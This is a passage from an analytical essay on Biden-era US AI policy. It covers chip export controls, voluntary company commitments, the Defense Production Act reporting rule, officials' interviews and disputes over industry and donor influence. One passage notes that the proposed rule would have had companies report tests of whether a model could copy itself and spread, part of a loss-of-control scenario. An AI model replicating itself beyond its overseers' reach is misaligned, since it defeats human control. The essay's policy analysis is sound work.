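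Buchanan describes himself as a maximalist who wanted to do "even more, even faster". Sullivan defends a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with important military uses and ordinary trade in the rest. He says he had to weigh Chinese retaliation, the interests of allies and companies, and disagreements inside the government. Before October 2022 his staff had considered how China might respond, including by withholding rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. He calls China's actual response, which included restrictions on gallium and germanium, "quite manageable".

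Sullivan also doubts that one more restriction would have been decisive. When Schneider asked about tougher action against Huawei, the Chinese technology company, Sullivan compared the idea to the argument that "real socialism has never been tried", though he said Schneider might be right. Buchanan accepts that a national security adviser has to balance concerns that "a dork like me" doesn't. Sullivan and Buchanan agree on the purpose of the controls but disagree about how much risk to take to achieve it.

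### How large is the lead, and what is it for?

The main evidence that the controls worked is the gap between American and Chinese chips. David Feith reported in *AI American Dream* in 2026 that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind an Nvidia chip from 2022. Feith credits American and allied export controls with a significant part of the gap.

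Those figures compare single chips, but China's total compute also depends on how many chips it makes, stockpiles, rents or smuggles. The 2022 controls also explain only part of the gap. As Sullivan acknowledges, the first Trump administration had already worked to keep the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China, and without those machines Chinese factories would have struggled anyway.

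Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the controls, was much less impressed with them. Toward the end of Biden's term, she told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that export controls were only "speed bumps". Sullivan told The Wire China that the controls were giving the United States a huge advantage in compute, as officials had intended. He said the story of whether this would become a lasting advantage in AI was "yet to be fully written". The Trump administration has since allowed sales of a chip he would have blocked.

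In October 2026, Sullivan estimated a six-month lead in AI, which is short for a country with chips several times better. Chinese developers may have made good use of the chips they obtained before the rules tightened, and they can learn from published research. Without the controls, there might be no lead at all, but there is no way to test this.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best defense of the policy is that "it buys us time", and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". He wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use that time to adopt AI. As a warning, he cites the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans used to overrun France in the Second. Chhabra adds that the chipmaking advantage can last only until China learns to make the machines itself, and being cut off gives China a strong reason to learn.

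People who worry about catastrophic risk can argue for a lead for a different reason: a country that is well ahead can stop to test a dangerous model without a rival overtaking it. This is reasonable, but a national lead helps with safety only if the leading companies agree to slow down together or the government can make them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another as well as with China, so a company that paused for six months could lose its customers to another American company even if China never caught up. Neither the chip controls nor Biden's order gave Washington the power to make these companies wait.

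## Why did officials stop at voluntary promises and reporting rules?

The Biden administration's only new legal requirement for frontier AI developers at home was that they answer the government's questions. Officials have since explained this restraint by saying that they had little time in 2023, had little legal power without Congress, and didn't yet know which rules would work. They also say they were laying groundwork for the next administration.

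The best-supported explanation is that officials lacked the legal power to go further. That is largely why Biden created no licensing system, but it didn't stop officials from working out what they would have asked Congress for.

### The shortage of time

Officials first defended the voluntary commitments as what could be done in a month. The work took longer than that, but their point is fair because nobody could have got a law through Congress that summer.

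That explanation is weak for the rest of Biden's term. He remained president for another 18 months, and the White House collected more signatures in September 2023 and July 2024. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House asked all 16 companies for essentially the same promises, even though some of them largely didn't develop models. Officials could tailor promises to individual companies. In 2024 they obtained a separate set about sexual images that people make or share without consent, and they gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit the platforms each company runs.

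This is only a guess, but the White House may have thought a second round of safety promises was unnecessary because several of the same companies made further promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### What a president can order without Congress

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, explains in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that a government agency can normally make a rule only if Congress has passed a law allowing that kind of rule. For the reporting requirements, the Commerce Department relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information needed to administer the act or to study whether industry can support the national defense. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI industry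 in 1994.

The power to ask companies questions was a poor basis for rules about what they could build, and it also affected how officials could justify asking. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent reporting rule, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and most of the reasons it gave concern military supply. Officials wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and cybersecurity software would need the best AI models, so the government had to know who was building those models and whether they were reliable. The last reason is the danger that somebody might use a model to develop a biological weapon. In the press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), officials again stressed "defense-relevant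 capabilities".

Even requiring companies to answer questionnaires was controversial. According to Bullock, President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that using section 705 of the Defense Production Act to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses. After Biden signed the order, several prominent Republicans called its use of the act unlawful. Bullock thinks critics can reasonably call it bad policy but would have trouble showing that it was illegal, because Congress has widened the act's definition of national defense to include energy and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001.

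The gas example also weakens the officials' excuse, because it shows that a president can do more under the act than send out surveys. But caution was reasonable here, because requiring a license to train an AI model would have gone much further than moving gas during a shortage, and a defeat in court might have endangered the reporting requirement too.

### The exchange with Ezra Klein

Buchanan gave his fullest defense of the administration's restraint in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), a podcast episode released six weeks after Biden left office. He had called Klein, a New York Times columnist, to warn him that AGI, or something close to it, would probably arrive while Trump was president. Klein agreed with the forecast and was asking Buchanan to act on it, so his criticism is harder to dismiss than a skeptic's.

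Buchanan described the administration's record as modest. He said the closest it came to regulation was making the top few labs share their safety test results, which some chief executives estimated took one day of an employee's work. The companies hadn't asked for the requirement, and not all of them were thrilled about it. The work of the AI Safety Institute was "purely voluntary".

Klein pressed Buchanan on jobs. Buchanan said officials had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but doing anything robust would have needed Congress, which was "not in the cards at all", so the work was more of an intellectual exercise than a policy one. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and asked whether officials had at least had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write up a list of options. Buchanan said they hadn't, because of the obstacles to using AI in government. Klein called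 that "slightly damning".

Buchanan said nobody from the administration was claiming to have solved the problem. He said they were "building a foundation" for a technology that would arrive after they had left, and that the next team would have to deal with it.

Klein said he found it frustrating that people tell him perhaps the most transformative technology in history is two or three years away, but "things get a little hazy" when he asks what to do about it. By Buchanan's account, the administration had done very little to hold AI back, yet people who wanted faster development still attacked it. Klein wondered whether the policy debate was about anything more than the tone of people's rhetoric.

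Buchanan replied that there should be "an intellectual humility" about such decisions, and that a government has to understand what it is doing and why before it acts. He thought one could consistently conclude from the trend lines that very powerful AI is coming soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 and 2028. After the interview, the newsletter Understanding AI described the same difficulty in a headline, *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*.

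### How good is the foundation argument?

Documents from 2023 support part of this explanation, since officials presented the commitments as only a first step. But Biden was running for a second term that year, and his aides had good reason to hope they would be the next team. Buchanan allows for this by saying they wanted to set up their successors for success "whether it was us or someone else". Still, the election result has partly shaped the account of an administration preparing to hand over its work.

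Buchanan also has a good reason for starting with institutions. He says AI is the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Defense Department basically didn't fund. The government understood nuclear weapons, GPS and the early internet partly because it had paid for them, and it could influence how they developed. It had to get its knowledge of AI from outside. The AI Safety Institute brought in specialists and signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and, according to Buchanan, xAI, which isn't one of the 16 companies that made promises to the White House. Wang and colleagues report that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements gave the institute direct access to models for risk assessments. A government is much better placed to write rules about testing once it has tested models itself.

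If Buchanan expected something like AGI during the presidential term that began in 2025, the years before that term were the time to prepare laws, because Congress is slow. He listed several decisions for the new administration, including whether voluntary testing should become mandatory. That question was already obvious in July 2023, so it is surprising that he had no answer to it in March 2025.

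Much of the foundation was also easy to remove because it consisted largely of an executive order, voluntary agreements and a draft rule. Trump revoked the order on his first day. When the interview came out, Biden's national security memorandum was still in force, as was a January 2025 order to speed up construction of data centers and power supplies. Neither gave the companies a safety duty comparable to the reporting requirement.

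### When humility is a good reason

The policy on open-weight models fits Buchanan's humility argument best. Companies such as Meta publish their model weights online for anyone to download. This helps other developers build on the models, but it also lets people remove safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. Buchanan said officials didn't have an answer when Biden signed the order in October 2023, so they asked for public comments. In a report in about July 2024, they concluded that there wasn't yet evidence to justify restrictions and that the government should keep watching. Buchanan said they had "resolved it one way by not doing anything".

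People can disagree with that decision, but officials made it after an inquiry and said what would make them reconsider. Waiting for evidence also carried a risk, because nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

Despite this humility, the same administration imposed the chip controls, which were costly and rested partly on a forecast about AI. Buchanan again defended the controls as "robustly good" whatever the forecast. But at least one domestic measure, protecting model weights from theft, is also sensible whether AI transforms the world in two years or in twenty, and officials never made it compulsory. Buchanan told Klein that he worried about hackers getting into the labs and about researchers discussing valuable techniques at San Francisco parties. He said he couldn't imagine anything more nonpartisan than protecting these companies.

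Yet on this subject the administration required only that developers report how they protected their weights, and in the October 2024 memorandum it offered to help them do so. Buchanan said there "wasn't a ton of time" to build on that offer. That is true of the three months the administration had left, but it doesn't explain why the offer came 15 months after the companies had promised to protect their weights. Lack of knowledge is a poor excuse here, and officials have a better one in their lack of legal authority.

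### Sullivan's four categories

Jake Sullivan reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In his summer 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said policy had to treat transformative AI within a couple of years as a "distinct possibility", though he didn't consider it inevitable by 2030. He said very capable people disagreed about the timing, and he didn't claim to know who was right.

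He sorts questions about AI into four "buckets".

| Category | Risks he named | Opportunities he named |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by groups or individuals; "wonder weapons" in the hands of a rival country | Stronger American defense, if the country keeps its lead and uses AI well |
| Economics | Lost jobs; wealth and power in very few hands | Higher productivity; progress on climate, energy and public health |
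| Society | Misinformation and alienation | Teachers, doctors and personalized medical care for everyone |
| Existential | A "robot apocalypse" | Superintelligence that leads to "nirvana" and to space |

Sullivan says the government should act on a risk or opportunity if it can take a step that would help, and only then. He applies this test to the first three categories and mostly sets the fourth aside, because he finds it "just too imponderable at the moment". He describes himself as a linear, concrete thinker who struggles with ideas such as AI that repeatedly improves itself.

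Sullivan's interviewer, Labenz, said he probably took the existential questions more seriously than Sullivan did. Sullivan objected: "Just to be clear, I take them seriously." He said he felt less equipped to answer them than to deal with cyberattacks in 2025 or job losses, and that work on those problems would build "muscles" for the harder ones. His actions support his claim that he took the questions seriously. He had read *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI research speeds itself up and produces superhuman systems within a few years. He shared it widely and called technologists to ask how plausible it was, and some told him it was entirely credible.

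Sullivan concluded that the government should develop rules, standards and tools now, and decide when to use them as the technology becomes clearer. That is a sensible way to handle a forecast that experts dispute, because preparing does little harm if the forecast is wrong. But he gave this advice after leaving office, and it is much less clear that the Biden administration had followed it. The tools he meant might include a draft law or a tested procedure for stopping a dangerous release, but he mentioned neither in the interview.

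Labenz noticed that the argument depends on having enough time. Learning from ordinary problems works if the extreme ones are ten years away, but may not if they are two years away. Sullivan's view that Congress usually waits for real-world impacts makes this difficulty worse. If he is right, someone has to be ready to use the tools before Congress is willing to. He wants the decision to come out of a careful dialogue between Washington, Silicon Valley and the rest of the country, which could easily take longer than the emergency allows.

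The fourth category was also easier to assess than he suggests. The 2024 proposal would have required companies to report test results, including whether a model could copy itself and spread. That ability is part of the loss-of-control scenario, and companies can test for it without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. After the recording ended, Sullivan told Labenz that people who worry about AI should describe their worst scenarios as concretely as they can, so that officials know what to plan for. This was good advice, and his administration had already begun to follow it.

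### Too little or too much?

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the power of large technology companies, also objects to the officials' restraint, but for the opposite reason to Klein. Klein thinks AGI is close and wanted officials to act as if they believed it. AI Now thinks talk of AGI is the problem, because it gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect people's lives. It says the government was the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump, using investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead. It cites Klein's interview with Buchanan as evidence.

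Some of that evidence is good. Buchanan said the administration was ready to move very fast in developing AI, and the January 2025 order on data centers directly helped the companies. His answer about jobs also fits the charge, since officials expected a large disruption and put off the policy work. Nelson's Blueprint and the 2023 order's civil rights provisions fit much less well because they addressed harms from existing systems. The charge also treats the Biden and Trump administrations alike, even though Trump revoked the order Biden had used to demand safety information from the companies.

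Other critics thought even these measures went too far. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that Biden was using an emergency law when there was no emergency. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, alleged that officials planned to confine AI to two or three large companies. In a speech in Paris that Klein played to Buchanan, Vice President JD Vance complained that people at AI conferences were often too averse to risk.

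Buchanan replied to Vance with the history of American railroads. Early trains crashed so often that people were reluctant to ride them, he said, until block signals, air brakes and standard track widths made railroads both safer and faster. Klein offered nuclear power as a counterexample. Its advocates believe that regulators largely stifled it after a few frightening accidents with mostly small death tolls. The railroad story is a good argument that safety rules needn't hold an industry back. But those rules came after many crashes had shown what went wrong, so they are a less helpful model when officials want to prevent the first disaster.

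The companies subject to the reporting rule complained much less than the people who spoke for industry. Bullock read the companies' public comments on the proposal and found that no leading lab objected to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of four times and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted the department to ask only for standardized information related to national security.

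The reporting rule's burden was small for companies spending billions of dollars on AI, though probably larger than Buchanan's "one day". The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would need about eight weeks of one person's time a year.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators word for word from the text of the commitments and applied them to 16 companies, which required 480 judgments. For each judgment, two of the researchers independently searched the company's own publications and gave a point only where they found sufficient evidence. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

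Many of the disagreements arose because the promises were vague. For example, the companies promised to protect children, and Meta earned the point for that promise by working with two child protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse there.

The overall average of 53% conceals large differences between the promises.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
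|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or image models, and most of them got full marks anyway |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
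| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed dangers |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give two different averages for the security of model weights, only because they score Palantir, a data analysis company, at zero in one place and 100% in another. Model weight security is the weakest area by either average. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about their security, as the researchers acknowledge. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

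The 35% score for red-teaming is arguably worse, because testing was the central promise and companies can describe their tests without much risk. But the score doesn't prove that they broke their word. The July promises left out existing models, so a company that signed then and never built a more powerful one may not have had to run any tests. Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model whether or not the promises covered it.

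The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The six highest scorers, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety. The most likely reason is that these companies were already doing more of what the White House asked. If so, officials can take less credit for the scores. Nobody has measured how the companies would have behaved if the White House hadn't asked.

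### Did agencies carry out the order?

In January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days of the order, as GovExec's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) reported. Stanford University researchers divided the order into 150 requirements and could confirm only 11 of the 21 that the White House claimed to have met by then, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. By the 180-day mark they could confirm 49 of 69, or 71%.

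Agencies may have finished some of the tasks that the researchers couldn't confirm, because the researchers relied on public information and agencies did some of the work in private. The researchers thought that agencies had made swift progress and had reported on it much better than they had under earlier orders on AI, but complained that some agencies gave too little detail for outsiders to check.

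Stanford HAI last updated the tracker in June 2024 and stopped work on it after Trump revoked the order. The 180-day check covered fewer than half of the 150 requirements, so there is no independent final count. A related Stanford RegLab study from January 2025 found that 19 of 24 major agencies had met the deadline for posting their plans for using AI responsibly, though the plans again varied widely in detail.

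These figures support officials' claim that they moved quickly. They are weaker evidence about safety, since many of the tasks were to write a report, issue guidance or appoint somebody.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

The reporting requirement was the most important part of the order for frontier AI. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. That month the White House said the department was already requiring developers to report their safety test results. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that this apparently referred to the survey, which was a single round of questions. But Biden had ordered the department to collect the information "on an ongoing basis".

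The department did not propose a permanent system until September. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell the department if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model above the order's compute threshold or acquire a very large computing cluster. Officials would then have sent questions about its plans, security and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. According to Bullock, a company that refused could have faced civil or criminal penalties. The list of topics was open-ended, so officials could have added new dangers as they learned about them, the kind of flexibility Sullivan later recommended.

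The reporting rule would have covered very little at first. The Commerce Department acknowledged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the limits for models or clusters. That range is strangely wide, given that officials had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though they may have kept it vague to protect confidential answers. Biden had aimed the rule at the next generation of models, so a low count in 2024 wasn't a defect in itself. The department left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

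In October 2024, Bullock expected the reporting requirements to survive unless the next administration scrapped them. The rule was still only a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Trump revoked the order two months later, and the department appears never to have issued a final rule. Officials therefore seem to have collected answers under the general reporting requirement only once, in the January 2024 survey. The Defense Production Act keeps those answers confidential, so people outside the government can't tell what officials learned from them or whether they acted on it.

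## What do rival accounts say, and what interests do the tellers have?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Donald Trump in 2024, says Biden's aides told him they would let only two or three large companies build AI. Officials dispute this. Reporters have linked several people who shaped the policy to institutions that received money from the same donor, Open Philanthropy, which officials mostly omit from their own accounts.

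Andreessen probably heard a forecast about the AI market and later retold it as a plan. The reporting on Open Philanthropy is better supported, and it helps explain why the order's rules on large models took the form they did. It doesn't change the explanation of why the White House acted in 2023.

### What Andreessen says officials told him

Andreessen runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. In July 2024, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the number one threat to technology startups. Less than two weeks later, their podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) explained which candidate they would support. In the episode, Horowitz said they had met Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo but had "attempted and failed" to meet Biden (quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*).

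Andreessen makes his claim most fully in a recording that Klein played to Buchanan on The Ezra Klein Show in March 2025. Andreessen says he and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024 and met "very senior people in the White House". By his account, they said that in a second Biden term AI would be "only a function of two or three large companies", which the government would directly regulate and control. He says they also said there would be no startups, and people would no longer be able to write code and release it on the internet.

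Andreessen had told the podcast host Joe Rogan much the same in late November 2024, according to a sympathetic opinion column, the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. He said officials had warned him against even starting startups because "there's no way that we're going to permit that to happen". When Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!"

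In July 2024, two months after the meetings, Andreessen gave a weaker account. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that he expected Biden's order to create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the oil producers' cartel. He then asked, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?" He probably would not have asked this if officials had recently told him that they planned a cartel.

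Andreessen also gave a different reason for turning to Trump, a proposed 25% tax on unrealized capital gains, which he called "the final straw". Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025) reports him saying that his shift crystallized after Biden snubbed him at the White House. He may have had several reasons for the endorsement, but he has treated at least two of these as the decisive one.

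Horowitz also described something milder in July. He complained that people in the inner White House thought they knew that startups wouldn't be important and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". That is a forecast about who will be able to afford the technology, whereas in Andreessen's later versions the government will enforce the small number of companies.

Perhaps the two men held back in July out of respect for a private conversation. But Andreessen did repeat another White House remark that month, calling it "verbatim". An official had supposedly said that the government classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to any area of mathematics that was taking AI in a bad direction. Hetzner names no official. The history is broadly right, because American law has restricted information about nuclear weapons design since 1946. But neither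 Biden's order nor the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule would have classified any research.

### How other people remember it

Three days before he left office, Sullivan told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. He said Andreessen had urged him to consider opportunities as well as dangers, particularly whether the world's AI applications would run on American "rails" or another country's. Sullivan thought this "a very fair point". He was describing only his own conversation, so his account doesn't rule out that a colleague said something more alarming.

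Klein asked Buchanan whether he had been part of the conversation in the recording. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and remembered him raising concerns about startups and competitiveness. He pointed to the administration's record, including the order's long section on competition and guidance for agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors, but didn't say outright that nobody had made the alleged remarks.

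Buchanan added that "structural dynamics related to scaling laws" would push AI toward big companies, and that the administration had been working against this. Eight months earlier, Horowitz had complained that people in the White House believed almost exactly that about big companies. The two men are on opposite sides, but they agree that people in the White House expected a few companies to dominate and disagree about whether officials wanted this.

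Klein suggested another source of confusion. Some people who worry about AI safety argue that the government will have to regulate the most powerful models, and that it can't do so if anyone can download their weights. Klein thought Andreessen was arguing with that view, though Andreessen may not have heard it from the Biden administration.

Sam Altman of OpenAI also rejected the story in an interview with Bari Weiss, which Fox Business covered in *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said. He added that he had been in a room with the administration and other companies, and that nobody had proposed such an arrangement.

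Altman wasn't describing Andreessen's meetings, and he had a reason to deny any cartel, because his company would have been an obvious member. But he wasn't trying to flatter Biden's aides, since he doubted the administration was competent enough for such a scheme and said that apart from Raimondo, whom he admired, it was "not that effective".

Documents from the time mostly support the officials' account. In a January 2024 summary of a listening session on competition in AI, published four months before the meetings, the White House (2024) committed to applying antitrust law to new technologies. About two months after the meetings, officials decided not to restrict open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop people from releasing code. The order's reporting threshold was also so high that startups could mostly ignore it.

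These documents can't settle the matter, because Andreessen says officials were describing a second term that never came. The administration had given investors some grounds for suspicion. The White House (2023) list of attendees at the May 2023 meeting includes the heads of four AI companies and ten senior officials, among them Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo. A startup investor could conclude from that list that Biden's team had already decided which companies mattered.

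The most likely version is that one or more officials told Andreessen, perhaps bluntly, that only a few companies would be able to afford frontier models and that the government would watch those companies closely. Notes from the meetings could show that Andreessen was right and that this version is too kind to the officials, but none appear to have been made public.

### What Andreessen stood to gain

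Andreessen first told the story while explaining his endorsement of Trump. By the time he told it to Weiss in December 2024, he was advising Trump, who had won the election, and Fortune (2024) reported that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida resort. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, published by Weiss's The Free Press, reported that he had donated at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump groups. It also disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in The Free Press.

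His influence has grown since. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes that he now sits on the president's science and technology council. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), his firm is regularly the first outside call top White House officials make when considering moves on AI.

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, counts more than 142 AI companies in the portfolio of Andreessen's firm. The firm's investments include OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Andreessen also sits on Meta's board. He has given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, and his firm has given $50 million.

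These interests partly conflict. Andreessen's stake in OpenAI might have become more valuable if the government had protected two or three large companies. But a venture capital firm depends on new companies, and Meta publishes its model weights, so on balance he had much more to lose than to gain from tight control of AI. That gave him a strong reason to make Biden's policy sound as bad as possible, but also to be genuinely frightened by it.

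Techdirt argues that policy was never his real concern. In 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Techdirt found no sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted their choice. Their silence makes it less likely that they object to government control of AI on principle, but it is poor evidence about what somebody said to them in May 2024.

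### Open Philanthropy and Georgetown

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long funded work on catastrophic risk from AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) examines the foundation's links to the White House through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding.

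Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Documents that the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that he hired Buchanan, then a senior member of CSET's staff, to help with AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost of his White House work, and nothing in the documents suggests that a donor paid him for it.

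The article also reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the government. Buchanan helped design the chip controls, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. No document shows that Buchanan made policy for Anthropic's benefit, and the article acknowledges that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

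The dates also count against that conclusion. Buchanan published his argument about computing power in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic's first funding round, and the company didn't release its Claude models to the public until 2023, after the first controls. The controls helped every American developer that competed with Chinese ones. However, Open Philanthropy had already begun supporting CSET when his 2020 article appeared, so the dates are stronger evidence that he wasn't serving Anthropic than that the foundation had no influence.

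In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several agencies about such arrangements. He said there were "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organizations' funders, and claimed that large AI companies were pursuing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said Biden and Trump had both used the same law to hire AI experts.

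That is a good answer to an accusation of taking orders from a donor, but it doesn't address a subtler kind of influence. Open Philanthropy spent years paying people to study AI as a security problem, so when the White House wanted specialists in 2021, many of those available had come through an institution it supported. The foundation could have influenced policy this way without asking for anything. Whether this is a scandal depends partly on the alternative. Agencies had few AI experts of their own, and a government that refused everyone with donor ties would have known even less about the technology.

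Like Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Futures was a rich donor with people near the White House. It was the philanthropic venture of former Google head Eric Schmidt, who had large investments in AI. According to a Politico report summarized by Winters (2022), a lawyer at a privacy group, Schmidt Futures indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at OSTP, where he later became chief of staff, and had similar arrangements for other staff.

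OSTP later produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which emphasized discrimination and privacy. Those weren't the main concerns of the national security commission that Schmidt chaired, so a donor who helps staff an office doesn't necessarily see his priorities become policy.

### RAND and the order

In December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organization that Matheny had led since leaving the White House, had helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements for the most powerful models. Bordelon relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on a researcher who knew about the drafting. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND defended its help as the kind of advice it exists to give governments.

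Two months earlier, Bordelon had reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The fellowships show that the foundation was trying to build expertise across Washington, but the fellows' presence in congressional offices can't account for the order's contents, because Congress didn't write it.

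People at a think tank have some reason to exaggerate their influence when they talk to colleagues, but the text of the order fits the report well. Section 4.2 measures risk in compute and is stricter about models trained on biological data, and the RAND grants were for work on AI and biosecurity. This doesn't prove that RAND shaped the order, because Buchanan's group in the White House had thought in terms of compute since 2021 and could have arrived at similar rules on its own.

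There is less evidence that the reporting rule was a favor to AI companies. It burdened only the largest developers, not their smaller competitors. Buchanan told Klein that regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that suit themselves, was "simply not true". He helped make the rule, so his denial isn't enough on its own, but the rule's design gives it some support.

### What the officials leave out

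When Buchanan explained the origin of the chip controls to ChinaTalk, he credited the scaling laws, his White House colleagues and his superiors. "Many of us had written about this in 2019 and 2020," he said, without mentioning that he had worked at CSET or who funded it. He also mentioned Matheny, who had asked whether the government could find ten other technologies with as much leverage as chips. On a podcast, Reed mentioned only unnamed "great people" who drove the work on the order. Prabhakar explained the order's breadth without mentioning RAND or its funder.

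The omission may be innocent. Officials describing a decision usually talk about meetings and arguments, and few would list the grants behind each adviser's former employer. Donors can also be embarrassing to mention, and by the end of 2023 Open Philanthropy was controversial in Washington.

The omission matters little for explaining why the White House acted when it did. Open Philanthropy had been funding this work since well before ChatGPT, so its money can't explain a sudden change in the spring of 2023. The omission matters more for explaining the contents of the order, because the officials' own accounts don't explain its compute thresholds. The missing step in those accounts is a network of researchers who had spent years on compute and biological weapons, some of them already in government and others advising it.

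Biden's senior aides also described the policy differently to reporters in private than the administration did in public. According to Axios, they brought up ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every background conversation came back to China, and they basically said that nothing else mattered. This is two journalists' paraphrase of unnamed aides, and it may explain the chip controls much better than the domestic rules. Still, it suggests that rivalry with China mattered more to some aides than a listener would guess from Reed's stories about cloned voices.

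### Where the officials went next

Klein told listeners in March 2025 that Buchanan was "not a guy working for an AI lab" and that no big lab was paying him to say AGI was coming. In late 2025 Buchanan disclosed that he was advising Anthropic and other companies. Both statements can be true if he began advising after the interview, but his testimony from then on has a different standing because he was advising an AI lab when he gave it.

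His main claims hardly changed between the two interviews, and he defended the chip controls in both. The later interview deserves a little more caution where he recommends tighter controls on China, which Anthropic also wants, or names a paper by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the strongest technical signal of 2020. Many people with no tie to Anthropic would name the same paper.

| Person | Position or interest since | Testimony it bears on |
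|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | Teaches at Johns Hopkins University; advises Anthropic and other companies | The chip controls, and what AI companies asked for |
| Tarun Chhabra | Works at Anthropic | The chip controls |
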